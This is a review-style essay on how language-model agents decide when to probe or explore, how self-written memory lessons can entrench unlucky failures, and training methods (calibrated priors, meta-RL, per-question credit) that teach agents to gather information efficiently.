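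In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models relied on their first attempts in research tasks. This seems to conflict with TasteVal, but in TasteVal the model sees a score after every experiment, so a mediocre first attempt is obvious. Most research has no such score, and the researcher has to devise a way to check the work.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of their problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the best expert, who could see the score. With so few problems, the drop is not statistically significant. The model responded sensibly by building its own test sets in almost every run, often from public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data instead, and results on that data often predicted the real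 score poorly. If this pattern holds, newer models do try to check their work but have trouble finding a check that measures the right thing.

### Too many probes, or the wrong ones

An agent can also probe too much. A probe is wasted if no possible result would change what the agent does next. The coding agent would usually waste a probe by reading an unchanged file for the third time, or by asking the maintainer a question already answered in the documentation.

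Counting actions does not reveal this kind of waste. In the science laboratory that Ye and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B took 97.5 of its 100 steps on average and found 33.7% of what was there, while Claude Opus 4.5 took 97.8 steps and found 89.3%. Poor exploration can also hurt later performance. When the researchers gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, Claude's notes raised its average success rate on tasks by 8.6 percentage points, but the notes from all the small explorers lowered it slightly.

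The bandits with misleading names provide a small example of too much probing. In one version, Austin and colleagues warned the models that names might mislead and added "Make sure to explore". When the names were only flattering or insulting words, such as "excellent" and "awful", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite already tried every option in its first three turns. With the extra instruction, it later went back to options that had given lower rewards. In the field-planting version with swapped words, this raised its regret from 0.15 to 0.20. The repeats taught it nothing because the rewards never varied, but the model had been told that rewards were random draws, so trying those options again was not unreasonable.

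A third kind of error is to vary the probes too much. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the biased button. In each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable. The presses carry no reward or penalty, so their only purpose is to gather information.

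The best strategy in this game is always to press the available button that is most likely to be biased. After one red result, the chance that a button is biased rises from 25% to 37.5%. Pressing it again is a useful test, because a green result is five times as likely if the button is unbiased. Spreading the presses evenly produces weaker evidence, even though it looks more thorough.

Even late in a 15-round game, the buttons that GPT-5 pressed without extended reasoning were hardly more likely than average to be the biased one. With extended reasoning, the average probability that it had pressed the biased button rose to 61% by the end, still below that of an ideal player. Language models stayed too close to their best guess on the hill task, but they gave it too little weight in this game, so advising them to explore more would be a mistake here.

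### Telling the causes apart

An agent may probe badly because it has a wrong belief, fails to act on a reasonable one, or loses track of its history. It may also be sensibly avoiding a downside that nobody has mentioned. These causes need different remedies, and some experiments can distinguish them.

Changing the labels while keeping the rewards fixed isolates the effect of a prior. By this test, a wrong prior explains most of Qwen3-32B's failure with rank labels, but not OLMo's failure with meaningless labels.

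Guiomar and colleagues measure separately how well players gather evidence and how well they draw conclusions from it. They take the presses that a player made and work out how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the same results. The gap between this rate and the ideal player's 67.8% is due to badly chosen presses, and the rest of the player's shortfall is due to bad conclusions. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their presses and 5.8 through their conclusions. Eight language models with extended reasoning had about the same overall success, but on average they lost 5.1 points through their presses and 2.9 through their conclusions.

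Extended reasoning reduced the models' loss from bad conclusions by 10.9 points, but their loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Wrong beliefs were the larger problem without extended reasoning. With it, the models usually identified the likeliest button and named it at the end, but were less consistent about pressing it beforehand. gpt-oss-20b used more reasoning text on each press than on the final answer, so lack of effort does not explain the inconsistency in that model. Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and action in the same model. This failure differs from the one with misleading names, and correcting the model's beliefs would not remove it.

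How much an agent probes also depends on how its history is presented. Austin and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B either the raw list of its past choices and rewards or a summary with the average for each option. In the field-planting version with meaningless names, the summary raised the average number of options it tried from 2.0 to 3.0 and lowered its regret from 0.38 to 0.15. The raw list never had more than nine entries, so a full context window did not cause the difference. GPT-4 also did better in 2024 when it did not have to tally its own results.

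Past actions may also hold a model back simply by being in its context. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of queries across separate runs usually raised the best score, even though a single run could have made all the same queries. Guiomar and colleagues saw a related problem in one game played by gpt-oss-20b, where the evidence began to favour a different button around the eleventh round. With extended reasoning, the model's choices followed the evidence, but with little reasoning they kept following the early results. The model's internal activations showed the same difference, though one game is only an illustration.

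Caution can't explain the failures in the search tasks or the button game, where a bad probe did no harm and the agent had a fixed number of probes to use. It might explain failures in ordinary work, where running a test suite takes time and money, a question interrupts somebody, and users seldom say how much these things matter. A coding agent that skips a check may have reasonably assumed that the user is in a hurry. None of these experiments varied the stated downside of a probe while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether language models weigh such downsides at all.

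That test would be easy to run with the indexing tool. An agent that gives the tool a 20% chance of working should try it if nine tasks remain, but not if only one does. With nine tasks left, it should still try the tool if setup takes as much effort as 0.4 of a task, but not if it takes 0.6. An agent that makes the same choice in all of these cases is following a habit, even if it looks cautious or curious.

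## What happens when an agent stores lessons from its own past?

Many agents carry experience from one session to the next. After each task, the agent saves the full record of what it did and saw (the *trajectory*) or writes a short lesson from it. Before a later task, a program finds the stored items that look most relevant and adds them to the agent's context. The agent acts on them, and the result becomes material for its next lesson.

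Storing lessons can improve an agent's performance. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that empties a shopping cart one item at a time when a single command would do. One sentence in memory can prevent that waste in every later run. Such lessons raised the share of scenarios their agent completed by up to 14.3 percentage points on a held-out set of app tasks, and by 28.5 points on complex tasks.

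But an average gain can hide tasks that the agent fails because of memory. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. Another model, asked to find the causes, traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often because the item was wrong. Chance explains some of the other failures, since the agent also failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when the researchers reran it without memory.

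### How one failure becomes a rule

Suppose the indexing tool is equally likely to work 70% or 30% of the time, and text search is worth 0.5 per task. The agent tries the tool once and it fails. There is still a 30% chance that the tool works 70% of the time. Another try would lose 0.08 on average compared with text search, but there is a 21% chance that the next two tries both succeed, after which the tool would be worth 0.58 per task. With seven or more tasks left, the agent should try again.

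Suppose the agent writes "Avoid the indexing tool" instead. It might have written the same sentence after seven failures in ten tries, when the chance that the tool is good would be only 3%. The note leaves out the sample size, so a later session can't tell which case produced it. That session uses text search and never gets evidence against the note. This is incomplete learning again, but now the wrong estimate carries over to later sessions.

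As before, further use corrects the false impression left by a lucky success. If the bad version works on its first try, only three successes in the next ten tries lower the chance that the tool is good from 70% to 7%. But the agent still has to revise the note in which it recommended the tool, and it can't do that if its memory only adds entries.

Denrell and March called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in 2001. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that it persists even if a bad impression only reduces later sampling. For example, an agent might try a tool that works 70% of the time nine more times after an initial success, but only once more after an initial failure. The tool's observed success rate would average 0.73 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, for an overall expected value of 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.35 ≈ 0.62. Changing a stored lesson from "avoid"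 to "use rarely" would therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

Language-model agents write such rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent that tried a single combination of gems in a game and failed. Its later instructions included a rule against testing untried combinations. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent wrote in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and when the researchers erased every mention of it, the agent built significantly taller towers.

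### Do written lessons carry luck forward?

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how much a chance result affects later choices, which individual cases don't show, by assigning the results. Each of 256 invented worlds had a routine job, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that cost the same. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, which either worked or failed with a temporary error.

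A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of a published memory system called ReasoningBank. A new session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first. The log was long enough that one more result could not change which tool was better. Across 11 models, new sessions chose the worse tool at these rates:

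| Previous run | Irrelevant note | ReasoningBank lesson | Lesson after judging the decision | Lesson with a "no change" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

After an unlucky failure, the lesson raised the rate of bad choices from 0.4% to 11.6%, although it contained no new observations. It had this effect only when combined with the report of the failure. After a reported success, the rate with the same lesson was 0.2%. Nakayashiki can't tell whether the advice caused the increase or whether a second mention of the failure was enough.

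Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was only about 4 percentage points in the half of the worlds where the log stated that failures were independent. It was 18 points in the other half, where the failure could have meant that the tool was still broken. In one sample log, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145, so switching is right if the chance of a continuing outage is above about 28%. But models given the same failure and an irrelevant note almost never switched, so the failure alone does not explain the switching.

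After an unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 called the failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", which included the sample size that other lessons omit.

Lucky successes had almost no effect, perhaps because the log already contained evidence against the worse tool. Self-correction can't explain the result, because the experiment ended after one choice. Nakayashiki also points to ReasoningBank's separate instructions for failed runs, which focus on how to prevent the failure and so imply that somebody did something wrong, but this explanation is untested. In ordinary use, an agent without a log would have less evidence to weigh against a bad lesson, so the effect might well be larger.

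### Lessons that lose their conditions

In three of Nakayashiki's examples, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, but the agent applied it to its first choice of tool in the next run. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error and several others in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They gave agents tasks that the same model had already failed three times, let them learn only from failed attempts, and didn't tell them that they had failed. Annotators then compared each memory update with the record it was based on, for Qwen3.5-27B with three memory designs and GPT-5.6 Sol with one.

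Depending on the model, the design and the environment, between 19.5% and 35.1% of the updates dropped a necessary condition or were worded with more certainty than the evidence allowed. Between 25% and 53% identified the wrong cause, and 20% to 44% recorded a harmful step as a success. Between 23% and 43% contained instructions that could cause new failures. One update could have several of these faults.

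In a simulated online shop, for instance, an agent had to click "back" before starting a new search. It described this correctly in its reflection, but the stored rule was to always click "back" on a results page, which would stop it from ever opening a product. Another agent, working in telephone support, concluded from one failed call that it should hand the customer over to a person after three unsuccessful explanations. It followed this rule in two later calls while repairs were still available. In one of those calls, the agent itself had caused the confusion by telling the customer to look for menu items that didn't exist.

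These rates probably overstate the problem for a coding agent that can see a failed test, because Zhao and colleagues withheld the outcomes. Performance on new tasks improved slightly when they revealed the outcomes, and lessons from successful runs helped much more.

Even when the researchers removed the wrong lessons and kept only those that people had checked, the agent in four of five set-ups did no better on new tasks than it did without memory. The remaining lessons were true but too closely tied to the original task. Lessons can therefore be too narrow as well as too broad, and adding conditions helps only with those that are too broad.

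### Copying an error and deriving it again

An agent that stores whole trajectories avoids bad summaries, but it may copy bad actions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents, mostly with the older model GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. Its value depends on what the agent stores, as the success rates show:

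| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts close to the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new. To see why, the researchers ran a second version of the driving agent that retrieved the same examples with the correct answers filled in. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every attempt, and also when it stored only those a language model approved. Each copied mistake went back into memory as a new example to copy. With the strict filter, the agent eventually caught up with the corrected version, but that filter relied on known answers, which agents rarely have in ordinary work.

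Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish this *propagation* of an error from *reproduction*. An error propagates when the agent retrieves a faulty item and acts on it. It reproduces when those actions become the evidence for a new item with the same fault. Because of the note about the indexing tool, the coding agent might complete five tasks with text search and then write a second lesson that text search is the best method in this repository. If somebody deletes the first note, the second remains, and its five successes look like good evidence even though none of them tested the tool.

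The direct evidence that harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged lessons whose use correlated with lower success. In most of the six settings, lessons drawn from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. But agents may have retrieved the flagged lessons for harder tasks, and the researchers do not have the group sizes needed to judge the differences.

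A more useful comparison tested two versions of their agent. Both wrote guidance for each task from stored trajectories, but one discarded it afterward and the other kept it for later tasks. Discarding the guidance raised success in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. Across nine settings, the agent that discarded guidance averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for one that reused raw trajectories and 49.0% for one that reused stored lessons. Even when guidance is discarded, the trajectories still reflect earlier choices. If all of them use text search, the new guidance will probably recommend text search too.

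### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

The note about the indexing tool would do less harm if it read "Tried once and timed out on a very large repository". In a later session, the agent could then judge how much the failure matters and whether its current repository is similar.

WikiTrace, a memory system by Lee and colleagues, stores each lesson with the conditions under which it applies and a link to the run it came from. The agent can open that run if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. On eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 80 to 82 with three established memory systems, and 90.2 with WikiTrace. With the same lessons but no access to the runs, it averaged 87.0, so most of the gain came from the lessons. Access to the runs also reduced the agent's failure rate on usually solved tasks from 6.5% to 4.5%.

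Better instructions for writing lessons also help. One of Nakayashiki's variants tells the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. Another uses the same instructions after success and failure, and lets the model conclude that nothing needs to change. Both reduced the harm from an unlucky failure (see the last two columns of the table on the two tools), though neither did much for Mistral Large 4. The second cut Qwen 3.8 Max's rate of bad choices from 39.1% to 6.6%. No tool in the experiment really broke, so the experiment does not rule out that these instructions also make a model ignore failures it should learn from.

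A designer can also collect more evidence before storing a lesson. The prompt in *Memory as Belief* (2026) includes several attempts at the same task, labelled as successes or failures. If a tool works 84% of the time and failures are independent, three attempts will all fail only about 0.4% of the time, so an unlucky failure will usually appear alongside a success.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis to test. They found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Their system therefore specifies when a lesson should apply, then tries it on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it should not apply, and on tasks the agent already solves. It narrows or rejects lessons that fail. Of the lessons it accepted, 3.6% were harmful. The testing requires extra runs and an automatic way to check results,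 which is available in a repository with good tests but not for much office work.

### Deleting and retesting

Xiong and colleagues also deleted stored attempts that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When they judged results against known answers, deletion raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because it could remove good examples.

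This kind of deletion works poorly for the note about the indexing tool, because every task that the agent completes with text search counts in the note's favour, even though the tool might have done better. *RoMeRL* (2026) identifies a related difficulty. An agent that tries more of its stored memories gets more feedback on them, but also gives more of them undeserved credit or blame. To correct an "avoid" note, the agent has to use the tool again and record the result under the tool's name.

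Even a lesson that was once right may need retesting. *GLOVE* (2026) recommends treating memory as an editable hypothesis about how the environment behaves now. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful household tasks in which some commands had an old format. The success rate of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 72.4% without these records to 20.1% with them. Converting the old commands, which affected 19 of 877 lines, raised it to 82.1%, so deleting the records would have thrown away useful experience.

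An agent should not need many failures to notice such a change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) treats the safe reuse of a memory as a sequential test, which weighs each result as it arrives, and criticises systems that only count votes for and against a rule. Suppose a lesson has worked 50 times in a row. A tally would need 50 failures to return to zero. A sequential test might start with a 1% chance that the environment has changed, and assume that the lesson works 90% of the time in the old environment and 10% in the new one. Three failures in a row would raise the chance of a change to 88%.

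Such a test responds quickly only when the agent is using the lesson. An "avoid" note produces no failures to count, so the note should include a date for trying the avoided action again. For the tool that succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time, the agent should try it again immediately if at least seven tasks remain. After seven failures in ten tries, many more tasks would have to remain to justify another try.

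## How can agents be taught to probe when it pays?

A date on an old lesson can prompt an agent to test it again, but the agent still has to decide whether the test is worth running.

### When to stop checking

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this decision in a version of the 1979 Pandora's Box problem. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. The agent can check a box for the prize or commit to a box, which ends the game. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor g between 0 and 1. For a coding agent, the boxes could be functions that might contain a bug. Checking then means writing a test for one function, and committing means rewriting one.

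Suppose a bug is in one of two functions, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a correct fix is worth 1 immediately or g = 0.8 after one test. Rewriting the more likely function immediately has an expected value of 0.7. Testing it first shows which function has the bug, whether the test passes or fails, so the agent is certain to fix the right one and earns 0.8. The agent should therefore test first. If g were 0.6, it should rewrite immediately. The rule is to rewrite the most likely function if its probability is above g, and otherwise to test it.

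With three or more boxes, a failed check can leave the agent uncertain. Let q be the probability of the likeliest box and V the value of playing on with the others after a failed check. Checking is then worth

g × [q + (1 − q)V].

Since V can't exceed 1, checking is never worth more than g, so committing is right whenever q is above g. But committing can also be right when q is slightly below g. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and g = 0.6. If the first check fails, two equally likely boxes remain, and a second check is worth 0.6. The first check is therefore worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48, less than the 0.5 from committing. The simple rule would check here and lose 0.02 on average. The formula defines a small Bayes-optimal planning problem, which an agent can solve exactly by working backwards from the last box.

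Ding and colleagues gave 100 three-box problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the prompt included the probabilities and the model could reason before acting, it followed the optimal policy in 94% of the problems. Its average reward was 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the optimal policy. Without reasoning, it followed the optimal policy in 20%. With reasoning but without the probabilities, it did so in 23%, though no agent could reliably find the optimal policy without knowing the probabilities.

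### Supplying the missing probabilities

In most tasks nobody tells the agent these probabilities. Calibrate-Then-Act estimates them separately, corrects the estimates using cases with known outcomes, and puts them in the prompt as an explicit prior. The language model still chooses the action, whereas the controller that Papamarkou and colleagues propose would make that choice itself.

One test used 1,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Qwen3-8B could answer from memory or run one search first, but searching multiplied its reward by g. If the model is right 58% of the time after a search and g is 0.5, searching has an expected reward of 0.29, so the model should answer from memory whenever its chance of being right is above 29%.

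The model's stated confidence predicted that chance poorly. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.618. Ding and colleagues used a separate set of questions to replace each level of stated confidence with the model's actual accuracy at that level, which reduced the error to 0.029. But a low error does not prove that the model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The model's accuracy from memory was about 23%, so an estimate of 23% for every question would also have a low error.

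| Method | Searched | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Prompt, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Prompt, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Prompt with calibrated prior | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

A policy that used only the average accuracies, and searched whenever g was above 0.39, would earn about 0.26. The reasoning model beat this even without the prior, so its decisions to search depended partly on which questions it could already answer. The prior added only 0.01, mainly by making the model search more when the penalty for searching was small and less when it was large.

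The second task was to answer a question about a data file of unknown format. The model did not know which of three characters separated the columns, which of two quotation marks the file used, or whether to skip the first row. It could test these details one at a time or guess them and run its code, and each test or run multiplied the reward by a stated factor. A small separate network used hints in the file name to estimate the probability of each option. The option it rated most likely was right for 67% of the details, which was close to the highest accuracy possible because the researchers had drawn the formats at random.

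Each file appeared with four different penalties for running code, so only the penalty for probing varied. The best order of testing and running depends on that penalty. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8 and all three guesses are right 30% of the time. If a run multiplies the reward by 0.89, so that two runs reduce it as much as one test, guessing first and testing everything only after a failure gives an expected reward of about 0.56, compared with 0.46 for testing everything first. If a run multiplies the reward by 0.41, as much as four tests, testing first is better, at 0.21 against 0.18.

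Prompting alone and ordinary reinforcement learning both produced models that always tested before running any code, regardless of the penalties for tests and runs. The average reward was 0.229 for prompting (0.240 with the prior) and 0.259 for reinforcement learning (0.268 with the prior). After training, the prior's benefit was statistically significant only when the penalty for a run was no larger than the penalty for a test. When runs had the larger penalty, the models trained with and without the prior did equally well, which makes sense because testing first is then usually right.

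The method needs a good prior. With a uniform prior, the trained model's reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 from reinforcement learning alone. The reward was also 0.251 when the researchers swapped the probabilities of right and wrong options in 40% of the predictions, and it fell to 0.203 when the prior gave 95% probability to a wrong option. On these figures, a mediocre prior is worse than none, although Ding and colleagues emphasise that performance declines smoothly as the prior gets worse. A uniform prior implies that the file name carries no information, whereas a model without a prior can still learn from the name.

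### Rewarding an attempt for what it teaches

A designer can also change what training rewards. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on trials of up to three attempts at the same task. Every attempt starts from the same state, and the trial ends at the first success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context along with the record of the attempt. Each action in the first attempt gets credit for

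reward in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the second + 0.36 × reward in the third,

leaving out the discount within each attempt. The model also learns to write better reflections, because training scores each one by the reward of the next attempt.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task. It can follow its best guess, which succeeds 30% of the time on each attempt, or use the first attempt to look around, which succeeds only 10% of the time but raises the second attempt's chance to 80%. Ordinary training scores each attempt alone, so it favours the guess. If training also counts a second-attempt success after a first failure, with a weight of 0.6, guessing is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.43 and looking around is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53. Looking around is worth more for any weight above about 0.39, so the choice of weight determines whether training favours gathering information.

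This training raised success by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated online shop, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts. Models trained in the ordinary way gained little from trying again. One solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards at the first attempt and 51.6% within three.

An agent that has learned to use its early attempts well may still not know when exploring is worthwhile. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) told trained agents to try alternative actions whenever a phone app was in an unfamiliar state. Success fell by 3 to 5 points at all three model sizes for agents trained with Jiang and colleagues' method. Agents trained in other ways improved in four cases and got worse in five.

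Hua and colleagues therefore reward exploration only when the agent seems to need it. They train a second model to estimate how useful the agent's current memory is for finishing the task, and how useful it would be with the newly observed state added. The reward is the larger of the first estimate and γ² times the second. The discount γ is squared because the agent needs one step to observe something and another to use it. With γ = 0.95, exploring raises the reward only if the observation makes the memory at least 11% more useful, which is close to the stopping rule with g = 0.9. Across four sets of tasks, their agents did 20% to 60% better than existing methods, but training took about 30% more computation.

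### Credit for each question

Cross-episode training still rewards an agent based on whether its attempts succeed. If an agent asks ten questions and solves the problem, its useless questions get credit along with the useful ones. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) instead gives each question credit for how much it changed what the agent could believe.

The main test of ECHO is a game in which the agent has ten turns to identify a secret number. The agent asks about properties such as whether the number is even or lies in a certain range, and must send each question to the correct source out of five. The answers are truthful, and the main part of the reward for each question is the fraction of the remaining candidates it rules out. If the first question cuts 100 candidates to 50, the second rules out none, and the third cuts the 50 to 25, this part of the reward is 0.5, 0 and 0.5.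 ECHO compares each reward with the rewards from parallel attempts on the same turn, and makes the agent more likely to ask the better questions.

If a yes-or-no question has a "yes" answer for a share p of the candidates, it rules out an expected share of

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The reward favours questions that halve the candidates, because the average share ruled out is largest at p = 0.5. A question that only 10% of the candidates satisfy rules out 18% on average.

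A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8.0% of games before training and 45.3% after training with ECHO, compared with 43.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without special training. When training instead spread the total reward evenly over all turns, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 14.7%. Both training methods used the same rewards, so the difference comes from how they divided credit among the turns. ECHO also cut the share of new questions that ruled out nothing from 38.6% to 18.6%, while the share was 39.2% when the reward was spread evenly.

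Nath and colleagues also prove that ignoring its belief can greatly hurt an agent's performance. They constructed a problem, harsher than most real tasks, in which each answer is the key to the next question. An agent that uses the answers always succeeds over d steps, while one that ignores them succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d), or about 0.2% for ten steps.

The reward in this game is easy to compute because the program can list every remaining number. Nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a codebase, so the designer would have to approximate the belief. In a second test, a 7-billion-parameter model built structures from other agents' partial descriptions and was rewarded mainly for progress on the building. The ECHO-trained model completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or 5, but this is stronger evidence for crediting each turn than for crediting changes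 in belief.

The agent also earns reward for information whether or not it needs it. Eliminating any number helps in this game, but the same kind of bonus led one of Klenske and Hennig's controllers to explore a slope it would never cross. Every question uses one turn, so training can't teach the agent that asking a busy maintainer is a greater burden than reading a file. Nath and colleagues warn that their models might ask real people too many questions.

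### Practising exploration without a task

Ye and colleagues found that training small models on tasks alone made them explore less, and also tried training them to explore. In one of every six training attempts, the model had no task, and its reward was the share of items on the researchers' checklist that it discovered. At test time, the model could start the task immediately or explore first and write a summary to use during the task. The table gives average success in the household, laboratory and crafting environments.

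| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, acts at once | Qwen2.5-7B, explores first | Qwen3-4B, acts at once | Qwen3-4B, explores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the models that had practised it. But more than half of the improvement over task-only training appeared even when the model started the task without exploring first. Exploration training seems to have changed how the model reacted to trouble. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%.

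These success rates don't account for the exploration phase. By the stopping rule, raising Qwen3-4B's success from 77.2% to 79.5% is worthwhile only if g for the whole phase is above 0.97, meaning exploration must use up less than 3% of the task's value. Exploration is easier to justify if the agent can reuse its summary. Over ten tasks in the same environment, the gain would add up to 23% of the value of one task. Very brief exploration can be worse than none. When the researchers limited exploration to ten steps and gave the summary to an untrained model, that model's success fell.

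### Helping a model without training it

Some remedies leave the model unchanged. JafariRaviz and colleagues split a budget of 48 queries into two, three or four separate runs and kept the best result. On the tree task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 in a single run to 0.94 with four runs of 12 queries. On the clause task, it scored 0.78 with one run, 0.82 with two, 0.74 with three and 0.76 with four. Most of the other models also improved in most settings.

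Splitting cannot beat the best possible single run, because in a single run the model could make all the same queries and also use the results of the first 12 to choose the rest. If splitting helps, the model must be using its single run badly.

Random choice alone would explain the gain on the tree task. Half of the entrances lead to the maximum within 12 queries, so an agent that picks an entrance at random in each of four runs finds a good one at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%. The separate runs stop the model from spending all its queries on one bad branch, but they don't make it better at recognising a bad branch.

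JafariRaviz and colleagues also give a general condition. If one run with the full budget succeeds with probability Q, and each of k shorter runs succeeds with probability q, splitting helps when

1 − (1 − q)^k > Q.

Suppose a full run succeeds 30% of the time and a run a quarter as long succeeds 15% of the time. At least one of four independent short runs then succeeds 48% of the time. But if success is proportional to length, each short run succeeds 7.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is only 27%. Splitting therefore helps when the later part of a long run adds little. The agent also needs a way to recognise the best result, and these tasks provide a score for that. In a live repository, each run would need its own copy of the code.

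With periodic summaries, the model continues a single run, but a short summary replaces its history at intervals. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 48 queries. The best summary schedule raised the model's score from 0.33 to 0.62 on the hill task, from 0.71 to 0.82 on the tree and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the clauses. The best split reached 0.74, 0.96 and 0.63 on the same tasks. The summaries contained no new results, but the researchers had designed them for each task. The hill summary listed the unexplored intervals and included a question about whether the model might be stuck near a local peak. Part of the improvement may come from the researchers' knowledge of what the model was overlooking.

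A third approach makes the model vary its actions. The usual method, raising the *temperature* to make unlikely tokens more probable, often changes the wording but not the action. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) instead has the model list several distinct actions and discard any it has already tried in the same situation. The program then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those to which the model assigns higher probability. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of text-based cooking games from 31.4% to 45.5%.

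On a bandit problem with 500 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B had a regret of 90.0 at temperature zero, 34.6 at the best fixed temperature and 28.7 with DORA. Posterior sampling had a regret of 25.7. DORA gets an agent out of loops, but it doesn't estimate what the agent would learn from an action, so it could pick a useless one just because the agent hasn't tried it yet.

### Does learned probing carry over?

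Most of the evidence for transfer comes from new versions of familiar environments. Jiang and colleagues report that their agents did better on harder and unseen tasks than agents with ordinary training. ECHO's model was trained on secret numbers up to 100, and its test included numbers up to 200. Ye and colleagues moved objects around their simulated household, changed the conditions for using them and added distractions. The model trained on both tasks and exploration lost the least performance when it explored first.

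The kinds of action and feedback stayed much the same in all of these tests, so they do not show whether a model that learned to explore in games would also run the right checks in a company's codebase. The prior in Calibrate-Then-Act is especially tied to its training data. A network that learned what file names mean in one organisation may be wrong about another's, and a confidence correction fitted to trivia questions may not suit questions about code. A designer who uses the prior in a new setting should compare it with some real outcomes before relying on it, since a confident error did more damage than having no prior.

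The risk of probing can change too. Exploring on the first attempt is a good habit when every attempt starts afresh, as it did for Jiang and colleagues' agents, but a coding agent in a live repository may not get a second attempt.

### When the price of a probe is unknown

All of these methods treat the penalty for a probe as known and limited. Ding and colleagues state it in the prompt, each question in ECHO uses one turn, and JafariRaviz and colleagues set a fixed budget. Users rarely give a coding agent such figures.

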